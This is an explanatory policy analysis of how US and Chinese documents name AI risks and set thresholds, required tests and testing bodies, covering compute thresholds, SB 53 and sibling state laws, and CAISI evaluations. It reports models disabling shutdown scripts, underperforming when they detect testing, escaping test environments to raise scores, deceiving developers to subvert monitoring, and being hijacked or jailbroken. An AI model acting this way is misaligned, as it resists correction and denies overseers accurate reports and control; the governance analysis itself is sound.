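# Thresholds, required tests and testing bodies behind the AI risks named by the United States and China

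## What does a named AI risk need before it can set off any action?

Over the past three years, the US and Chinese governments have each published documents that list the severe harms advanced AI might cause. The lists overlap a good deal, and both include AI-assisted cyberattack, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop. Each entry is a risk category, which identifies a harm for officials and developers to worry about but doesn't specify when that harm has become real or who must act.

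Loss of control is the clearest example of a risk that is named without a threshold for action. In September 2026 TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, the third yearly edition of its guidance on AI risk. A boxed passage, based on industry reports, describes models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, by editing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models deliberately performed worse once they had worked out that they were being tested, and some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The passage is unusually concrete for an official document, but it contains no number for how many disabled scripts count as a loss of control, and no rule on whether the developer must report them or to whom. A company that wanted to act on the passage would have to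 decide these points itself.

### The risks that both countries name

The current American order on advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers only one of the three risks, cyber capability. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026 as Executive Order 14409. Other American documents extend beyond cyber capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered all three risks, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentions cyberattack and weapons. A 2025 California statute counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk.

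The main Chinese texts are TC260's frameworks. The weapons wording in the table comes from version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer analysed in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

| Risk category | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2023 executive order (revoked); 2025 AI Action Plan; Executive Order 14409 | Framework 3.0 |
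| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 2023 executive order (revoked); 2025 AI Action Plan | Framework 2.0, which adds missiles |
| Loss of human control | 2023 executive order (revoked); California's 2025 statute | Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 |

The same risk name can cover different worries. In version 2.0, TC260 wrote of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It feared that terrorists might get that knowledge from an AI system, not that a machine might escape its operators. The Chinese cyber category includes criminals with better tools, but also AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that start an attack unprompted because it helps them finish a legitimate job. A test of how well a model assists a hacker would not necessarily detect this behavior.

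Leading American developers had nearly the same list by mid-2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), every member of that industry body covers at least two of three domains in its safety policy: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. There is little dispute, then, about which risks belong on the list. It is harder to give each risk the threshold, required test and testing body it needs before it can set off any action.

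### Five questions

A named risk can set off action only if somebody can answer five questions about it.

1. What is the measurement? "Loss of control" is not a quantity. The share of trials in which a model ignores a shutdown command is one.
2. What value counts as too much?
3. Who must test? The duty can fall on the developer, a government agency or an outside laboratory, but it has to fall on someone.
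4. Who judges the result? The body that runs a test need not be the body that decides what the score means.
5. What follows? It might be a report to a regulator, extra safeguards, a delayed release, a halt to training, or nothing.

Good answers to some of these questions do not make up for missing answers to others. For example, the developer xAI has set a numeric limit for loss of control, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded in its comparison of company safety policies. The company's models must show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model states what it believes when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. This settles the measurement and the value, but xAI chose both and interprets the result itself. The measurement is also only distantly related to loss of control. A model can pass while lying in 49 percent of trials, and even one that almost never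 lies could still disable a shutdown script.

Executive Order 14409 is nearly the opposite. The White House named the Director of the National Security Agency as the judge but left the measurement and the threshold value to a classified process.

Questions three and four can have different answers in China too. In a state television report that 央广网 carried as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify, and regulators make spot checks. But in the same report Wang Zhiwei, an official from a technical centre under China's internet regulator, said that compliance testing still needed work, and that China lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safety guardrails.

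### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The answer to the second question is a threshold, a stated value or condition that separates systems under a duty from those that are not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguished three kinds of threshold.

A compute threshold is based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the American order of 2023 set its threshold at 10^26.

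A capability threshold concerns what a model can do in a test. The Frontier Model Forum cites Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario where someone is trying to build a biological weapon.

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, considering its likelihood and severity together. For example, in American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI risk threshold might cap how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

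The closer a threshold sits to actual harm, the harder it is to apply. A developer can work out a training run's compute before the run starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test, even a partly trained one. Aviation engineers can estimate risk from decades of component failures, but nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk with nearly as much confidence. Koessler and colleagues therefore gave each of the three kinds of threshold a different role. Compute works as a first filter that picks out models worth a closer look. Capability is the main trigger for extra safeguards or a pause. Risk estimates help to decide where to set the capability threshold. This involves deciding how much harm is tolerable, mapping the paths from a model's abilities to that harm, and then finding the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

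Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, better optimisation and new model designs all raise capability without any increase in training operations. A fixed compute threshold will therefore let through increasingly capable models.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, only companies were using capability thresholds. Regulators have since adopted them for cyber capability through Executive Order 14409. Company practice is still more detailed and has two steps. If a model crosses a capability threshold, a further assessment determines whether the developer may release it or continue training it with safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure.

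The value can start to drift at the second step. Some developers compare their model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. Others ask only what it adds to the tools already on the market, so each competitor's release moves the baseline. The Forum calls the result "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total keeps growing, although none of them crosses the threshold. It also reports the complaint that a fixed baseline puts a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both problems seem likely to be at least as serious between two governments as between two companies.

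### The main bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the federal government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the 2026 order.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and AI. TC260 writes most of the country's AI safety standards and works closely with the CAC. The CAC guided the drafting of Framework 3.0, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on 新华网, the state news agency's site. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) influences standards separately. Its 2024 guidelines steer another national committee, SC42, which handles AI standards more generally, and set a target of at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, according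 to *SAC/SC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European standards project in China.

### What binds a developer in the United States

The third and fifth questions (who must test, and what follows) depend on the legal force of the document that contains the threshold.

Congress or a state legislature can pass a statute that requires companies to test their models and penalizes those that refuse. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted, and a later president can cancel it, as Trump did with the 2023 order, which included a compute threshold. An agency rule binds companies if a statute gives the agency power to make it. The agency normally has to publish a draft and take comments first, and a court can strike down the rule if it goes beyond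 the statute. A voluntary agreement binds only those who sign it, on the terms they accepted.

Under Executive Order 14409, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House says that nothing in the section setting out this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and that the order creates no right enforceable in court.

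How voluntary this is in practice is disputed. A developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot stop the NSA from assessing one, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the agency might not tell the developer about the assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, likewise objected that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, went further and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders have had trouble settling the point because the government finalised the detailed framework in August 2026 without releasing it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October.

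### What binds a developer in China

China has no comprehensive AI law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes rules spread across several laws, regulations and mandatory standards, so a reader has to check which type of document contains a requirement.

The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws. One of them, the Standardization Law, sets out what every standard can and cannot do. The Standing Committee passed the current version in November 2017 by 148 votes to 1, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Government departments issue measures, which rank below laws but also bind companies. The main example is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023.

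Under Article 2 of China's Standardization Law, in AppInChina's translation, companies must implement mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones. Mandatory national standards are marked GB and recommended ones GB/T. According to China Justice Observer's summary of the law, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. *Recent China's Standardization Development* (Xu, 2026) treats GB standards as technical regulation, and as the only mandatory kind among the five levels of Chinese standards.

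Technical guides are even weaker. Some carry the mark GB/Z. Digital Policy Alert's *Intelligence grading of artificial intelligence terminals* records one from April 2026, a reference framework for grading how intelligent AI devices are. TC260's safety frameworks are also guidance, including the appendix that China's five risk levels come from.

A GB/T standard is formally voluntary, but it can bind a company if a law or measure refers to it or a contract requires it. Under the Standardization Law, a company that publicly declares that it follows a standard must also deliver products that meet it. For AI, the most important route is probably the regulator's discretion. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described this in a television interview that 杭州网 republished as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said Framework 3.0 is not mandatory law, but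 regulators can use it as a ruler when they examine a company, so companies had better measure themselves first. If that holds for a guide, it should hold at least as well for a formal national standard.

Businesses also appear to treat non-mandatory standards as binding. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a page by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, lists four standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025. Only one, on labelling AI-generated content, is a mandatory GB standard, but the page presents all four to clients as defining compliance, with pass/fail thresholds that a service "must meet".

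Guidance can also quickly become binding. TC260 published the first version of its framework in September 2024 and a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it four months later. The mandatory labelling standard was in force by September 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. They also note that control of political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The labelling standard is therefore a doubtful precedent for weapons or loss of control. For those risks, a recommended standard will have force mainly when a regulator is already deciding something about the company, such as whether it may open a service to the public, and only if the regulator chooses to ask about the standard.

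## What does the US threshold of 10^26 operations require, and where does it still apply?

President Biden introduced the compute threshold of 10^26 training operations to American policy in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. No federal requirement uses it today, but three states have put it into law. California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's phases in over 2027 and 2028. A developer that exceeds the threshold in any of these states must write, publish and report certain things, but doesn't have to stop training or give the model to an outside tester.

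### Counting the operations

Analysts usually estimate the compute of a training run with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four.

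Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 45 trillion tokens takes 1.08×10^26, just above. The total crosses the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, but nothing about the model changes abruptly there. A developer that wants to avoid the duties can calculate this in advance and stop at 41 trillion.

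Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3×10^24 operations, or about a thirtieth of the US threshold.

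The formula also covers only the main training run. Developers now follow that run with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Generating the attempts alone takes about two operations per active parameter per token. The wording of each law determines whether reinforcement learning counts towards 10^26.

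### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order applied to what it called a "dual-use foundation model". Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model had broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order named three such dangers:

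- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in many kinds of target;
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities. That was a sensible choice, since users sometimes get around safeguards. But the order contained no test for any of the three dangers, and no score that would count as a high level of performance. It used size as a substitute. Until the Secretary of Commerce worked out better technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to three things:

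- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking (over 100 gigabits per second) and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. The order included no explanation, but these models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered none of them.

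A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same training run would take about 29 days. Officials would therefore have learned from cluster reports where in the country someone could train a model above the threshold within about a month.

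A company developing or planning to develop such a model had to keep the government informed about its training plans, who owned the model weights (the trained parameters) and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Biden imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, using a power that Congress had already granted.

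The duty to report red-team results was limited. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had conducted no such tests had no results to report. The four subjects did not include deception, although the definition had named it as the means by which a model might escape control.

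The order's reporting section did not bar a company from releasing a model, whatever the test results. If a company had reported that its model gave real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, it would have had to describe what it had done to meet its safety objectives, but the section would not have prevented the release. The order also set no limit on how large or capable a model could be.

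Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim definition of such a model combined the 10^26 threshold with the cluster threshold. The reports would have covered a Chinese company that rented enough American servers to train such a model, but not one that trained on its own machines in China.

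### The federal rules that followed

The Commerce Department tried to turn the reporting duties into a regular rule. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies above the thresholds would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-team tests, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2024).

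The bureau expected the rule to affect only a small number of well-resourced technology companies. The rule would have been more serious for them than the order because, as Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* pointed out, companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties. The law firm expected a final rule within months, but none had appeared when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025.

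A week earlier, the same bureau had used the threshold in its AI diffusion rule. The rule put the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) under export control if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world. This was the only federal use of the threshold that could have stopped a company from doing something, although it restricted where a company could send a model, not whether it could build one. The rule was based on export control law, so it outlasted Biden's order by a few months. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

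Federal policy has since moved away from compute thresholds. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The state laws that still use the number

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026.

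The three laws, which share most of their wording, define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Biden's order didn't specify whether later training counted. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above, at 9.6×10^25 operations, would become a frontier model if its developer added just over 4×10^24 operations of reinforcement learning.

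Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company above the compute threshold has to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
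|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
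| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline in all three states is 24 hours.

#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk is also common to the three laws. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

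- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition is only part of a risk threshold, because these figures specify severity but not likelihood. A "foreseeable and material" risk could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Because the statute doesn't say which, two developers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether their model poses a catastrophic risk.

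The cyber clause in the state laws is narrower than the one in Biden's order, which covered models that enable attacks by anyone. The state laws require the model to act without meaningful human oversight. A criminal gang that closely directs a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid might therefore fall outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

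A separate list sets out which incidents a developer must report, and it is more specific about loss of control than most official documents. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model disabled a shutdown script, as in the example from TC260's framework, during an evaluation built to tempt it, the developer would not have to report it. If the model did so in ordinary use and hid the fact, the developer might have to report it, depending on how the developer judged the increase in risk.

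#### The developer sets its own thresholds

The 10^26 threshold determines which companies have duties, but the developer decides when a model is too dangerous. It must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Before or when it releases a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

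The developer has to comply with its own framework, so in principle a promise to pause is legally enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to stop training when a model reaches a certain level of skill with pathogens, and the company continues anyway, the Attorney General can sue.

There are two reasons not to expect much from this. The company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The one million dollar penalty is also small. It is 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue at which a company counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. A company that expected to lose its lead by pausing would be unlikely to pause just to avoid that fine. Bad publicity and whistleblower protections may well matter more than the fine.

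The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has one provision that looks more like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but not how dangerous the model is, so this provision gives state officials no ground to refuse a complete form because of a bad test result.

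The New York act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, wherever they are based. A Chinese company with enough revenue and a large enough model would presumably have the same duties as an American one if it served customers there. Collecting a penalty would probably be harder if the company had no American assets.

#### Audits and outside tests

None of the three states requires anyone outside the company to test a model. In California and New York, the developer's framework must cover its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its release summaries must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Under this wording, a company could answer that they were not involved at all. Earlier drafts of the New York bill included outside audits, but the legislature dropped them from the final version, according to MultiState's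 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The Illinois General Assembly went further in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The company publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The penalty section of the bill that the General Assembly considered makes failing to have an audit a violation in itself.

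This audit checks compliance with standards that are largely the company's own, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) noted. An auditor could catch a developer that promised to test its model for biological weapons skills and then skipped the test, but would have much less to report if the developer ran an easy test as promised. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the audit provisions don't require it to run the model.

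Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could override California's 10^26 threshold.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement SB 53, describes the law as a way out of a dilemma about evidence. If legislators act before they have enough evidence, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose their reasoning, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The idea came from *The California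 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared at the governor's request.

The study found that dangers that were hypothetical when the bill passed had become documented in the law's first year. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

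They also found that much of the law's effect depends on choices California is still making about which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail seems especially important because the Attorney General will find it very hard to prove a breach if a framework commits a company only to "appropriate" testing, but could fairly easily enforce a framework that names tests and scores.

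Singer and colleagues say SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research, which might then improve very quickly. Verification is therefore still the weaker half of "trust but verify". Two of the study's writers now work at organizations it concerns, one at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and the other at Anthropic, which has to comply with the law.

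### How many models are above the line

Any count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is an estimate, because developers of the largest models seldom publish their parameter and token numbers. The state laws don't require them to. California's transparency report must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in October 2025 outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major laboratories to cross the threshold soon. That estimate is now 14 months old, and the American total is almost certainly higher. Every leading American developer very likely has at least one model above the threshold by now.

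The Chinese number is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment judged that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the threshold, which is consistent with the calculation for V3. A developer at V3's level would need roughly 30 times as much compute to cross it. Chinese companies have since trained larger models, some of which may exceed the threshold, but they haven't published the training figures needed for a reliable count.

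Illinois may soon partly answer this for companies, but not for models. The bill there required the state's emergency management agency to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, a duty that begins in January 2027.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Critics of the threshold have a strong case that training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of danger. The most familiar reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The actual rate is uncertain, but if the compute needed halved every year, a capability that takes 2×10^26 operations now would take 10^26 next year and 5×10^25 the year after. New models with the abilities that first worried legislators would then fall outside the law.

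A developer can also stay below the threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. The state laws count the compute used for a model's own training run and later modifications, but they don't mention the compute used for a different model whose outputs served as training data. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) listed distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete. The institute does not oppose thresholds, but it argued that legislators should expect to revise them.

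California, New York and Illinois all count reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving compute out of the main training run. But an operation spent practising cyberattacks counts the same as one spent reading ordinary web pages. A model with a main run of 9.6×10^25 operations and another 3×10^24 of intensive training in breaking into computer systems totals 9.9×10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. A model with a main run of 1.08×10^26 and no such training is above it, although it may well be less dangerous.

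The laws don't count compute used at run time. Many current models do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer, make many attempts or work in teams. For the 400-billion-parameter model, generating a token takes about 8×10^11 operations, so a million tokens of reasoning take 8×10^17. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the training threshold, but it can let the model complete a difficult task it would otherwise fail. The same model can therefore be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

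Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They reply that the number only selects models for closer examination, the role Koessler and colleagues gave it. It suits that purpose because it is available before a training run starts and requires no agreement on how to measure skill with pathogens or software exploits. California's legislature evidently valued these features. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and it must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the decision is and whether outsiders can verify it.

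The reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. Developers of the harmless models do some unnecessary paperwork, and the revenue test spares small companies most of it. The dangerous models are a bigger problem because the filter never selects them for examination. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

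The reply also depends on a serious examination of each model the filter selects. The state laws currently leave that examination to the developer, which picks the tests and sets the passing mark. A more accurate compute threshold would not change this. If the laws required certain tests and an independent judge, a rough first filter would be much easier to defend, and officials could set it low enough to catch most of the models that now fall below it.

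Officials can also examine a model without any compute threshold, at least when its weights are public. DeepSeek's models fell below the California law's threshold, but CAISI, the federal testing unit, tested them. The Carnegie Endowment reported that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its instructions or safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that a model trained with a small fraction of 10^26 operations can have serious security weaknesses. It doesn't prove that the threshold missed a catastrophic risk, because a model with weak safeguards may not have dangerous capabilities.

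## What can the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test, and can it compel anyone?

CAISI can test any model whose weights are public, and any other model whose developer agrees to give it access. It can't force a developer to agree, or delay or stop a release after a bad result. Its reports on Chinese models show in some detail how a government tests a frontier model, but they compare models with each other rather than with a limit set beforehand.

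### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, just after Executive Order 14110. NIST has never regulated AI, and companies are mostly free to ignore its standards. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted it to focus on national security and competition with foreign AI, and to oppose foreign rules that burden American companies.

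Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, released a month later, CAISI was also to work with American developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks. It was to examine Chinese models for security flaws and for censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

CAISI has since changed its name again. Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the unit is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NASA staff were hurrying to obey the same order in October 2026, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026). Nearly all of the unit's published evaluations carry the older name.

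NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's current tasks. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". The page does not list loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for it, but none of the named priorities covers an American model that disables its own shutdown script.

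No statute established CAISI. One Commerce secretary created it, another rebuilt it, and a future one could close it without asking Congress. Congress has funded it through NIST's budget, with up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024. That is very little for this kind of work. By comparison, Z.ai, a Chinese developer whose model CAISI tested in 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and is much smaller than the leading American companies.

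### What the developers agreed to

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies promised to give it access to major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. In return, the institute would suggest safety improvements. In May 2026 CAISI also made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All of these agreements are voluntary.

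The first public results came in late 2024, when the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. They compared each model with earlier ones on biology, cyber capability, and software and AI development.

A more recent report shows that CAISI's access can include running models without safeguards that ordinary customers can't remove. For its 2026 evaluation of a Chinese model, CAISI also ran three American models for comparison (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are separate filters around a model that block dangerous requests and answers. With them on, a test would partly measure the filters, and the tester might conclude that a model could not write an attack when it could. CAISI left on the model-level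 safeguards, which are the refusals trained into the model itself, so even these scores may be somewhat below what the models can do.

CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services and did not hold their weights. The developer therefore keeps control of the model throughout the test and can presumably end CAISI's access.

The company decides how to respond to a bad result. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, an attacker could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The system worked well in this case, but the repair was quick and OpenAI's own customers were the likely victims. If CAISI found that a model gave real help to someone making a nerve agent, the company might have to delay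 the model for months while competitors went ahead. CAISI could warn the company and other parts of the government, but it could not order the delay itself.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI can test most leading Chinese models without an agreement because their developers publish the weights. It downloads the models and runs them on servers it controls. Every evaluation of a named model that NIST lists since the center was renamed in 2025 has tested a Chinese model.

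In the first evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. The American models did better, and the gap was especially wide in security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's parent department wants American AI to win, which is a reason to treat CAISI's overall verdicts a little more cautiously than its scores.

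In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

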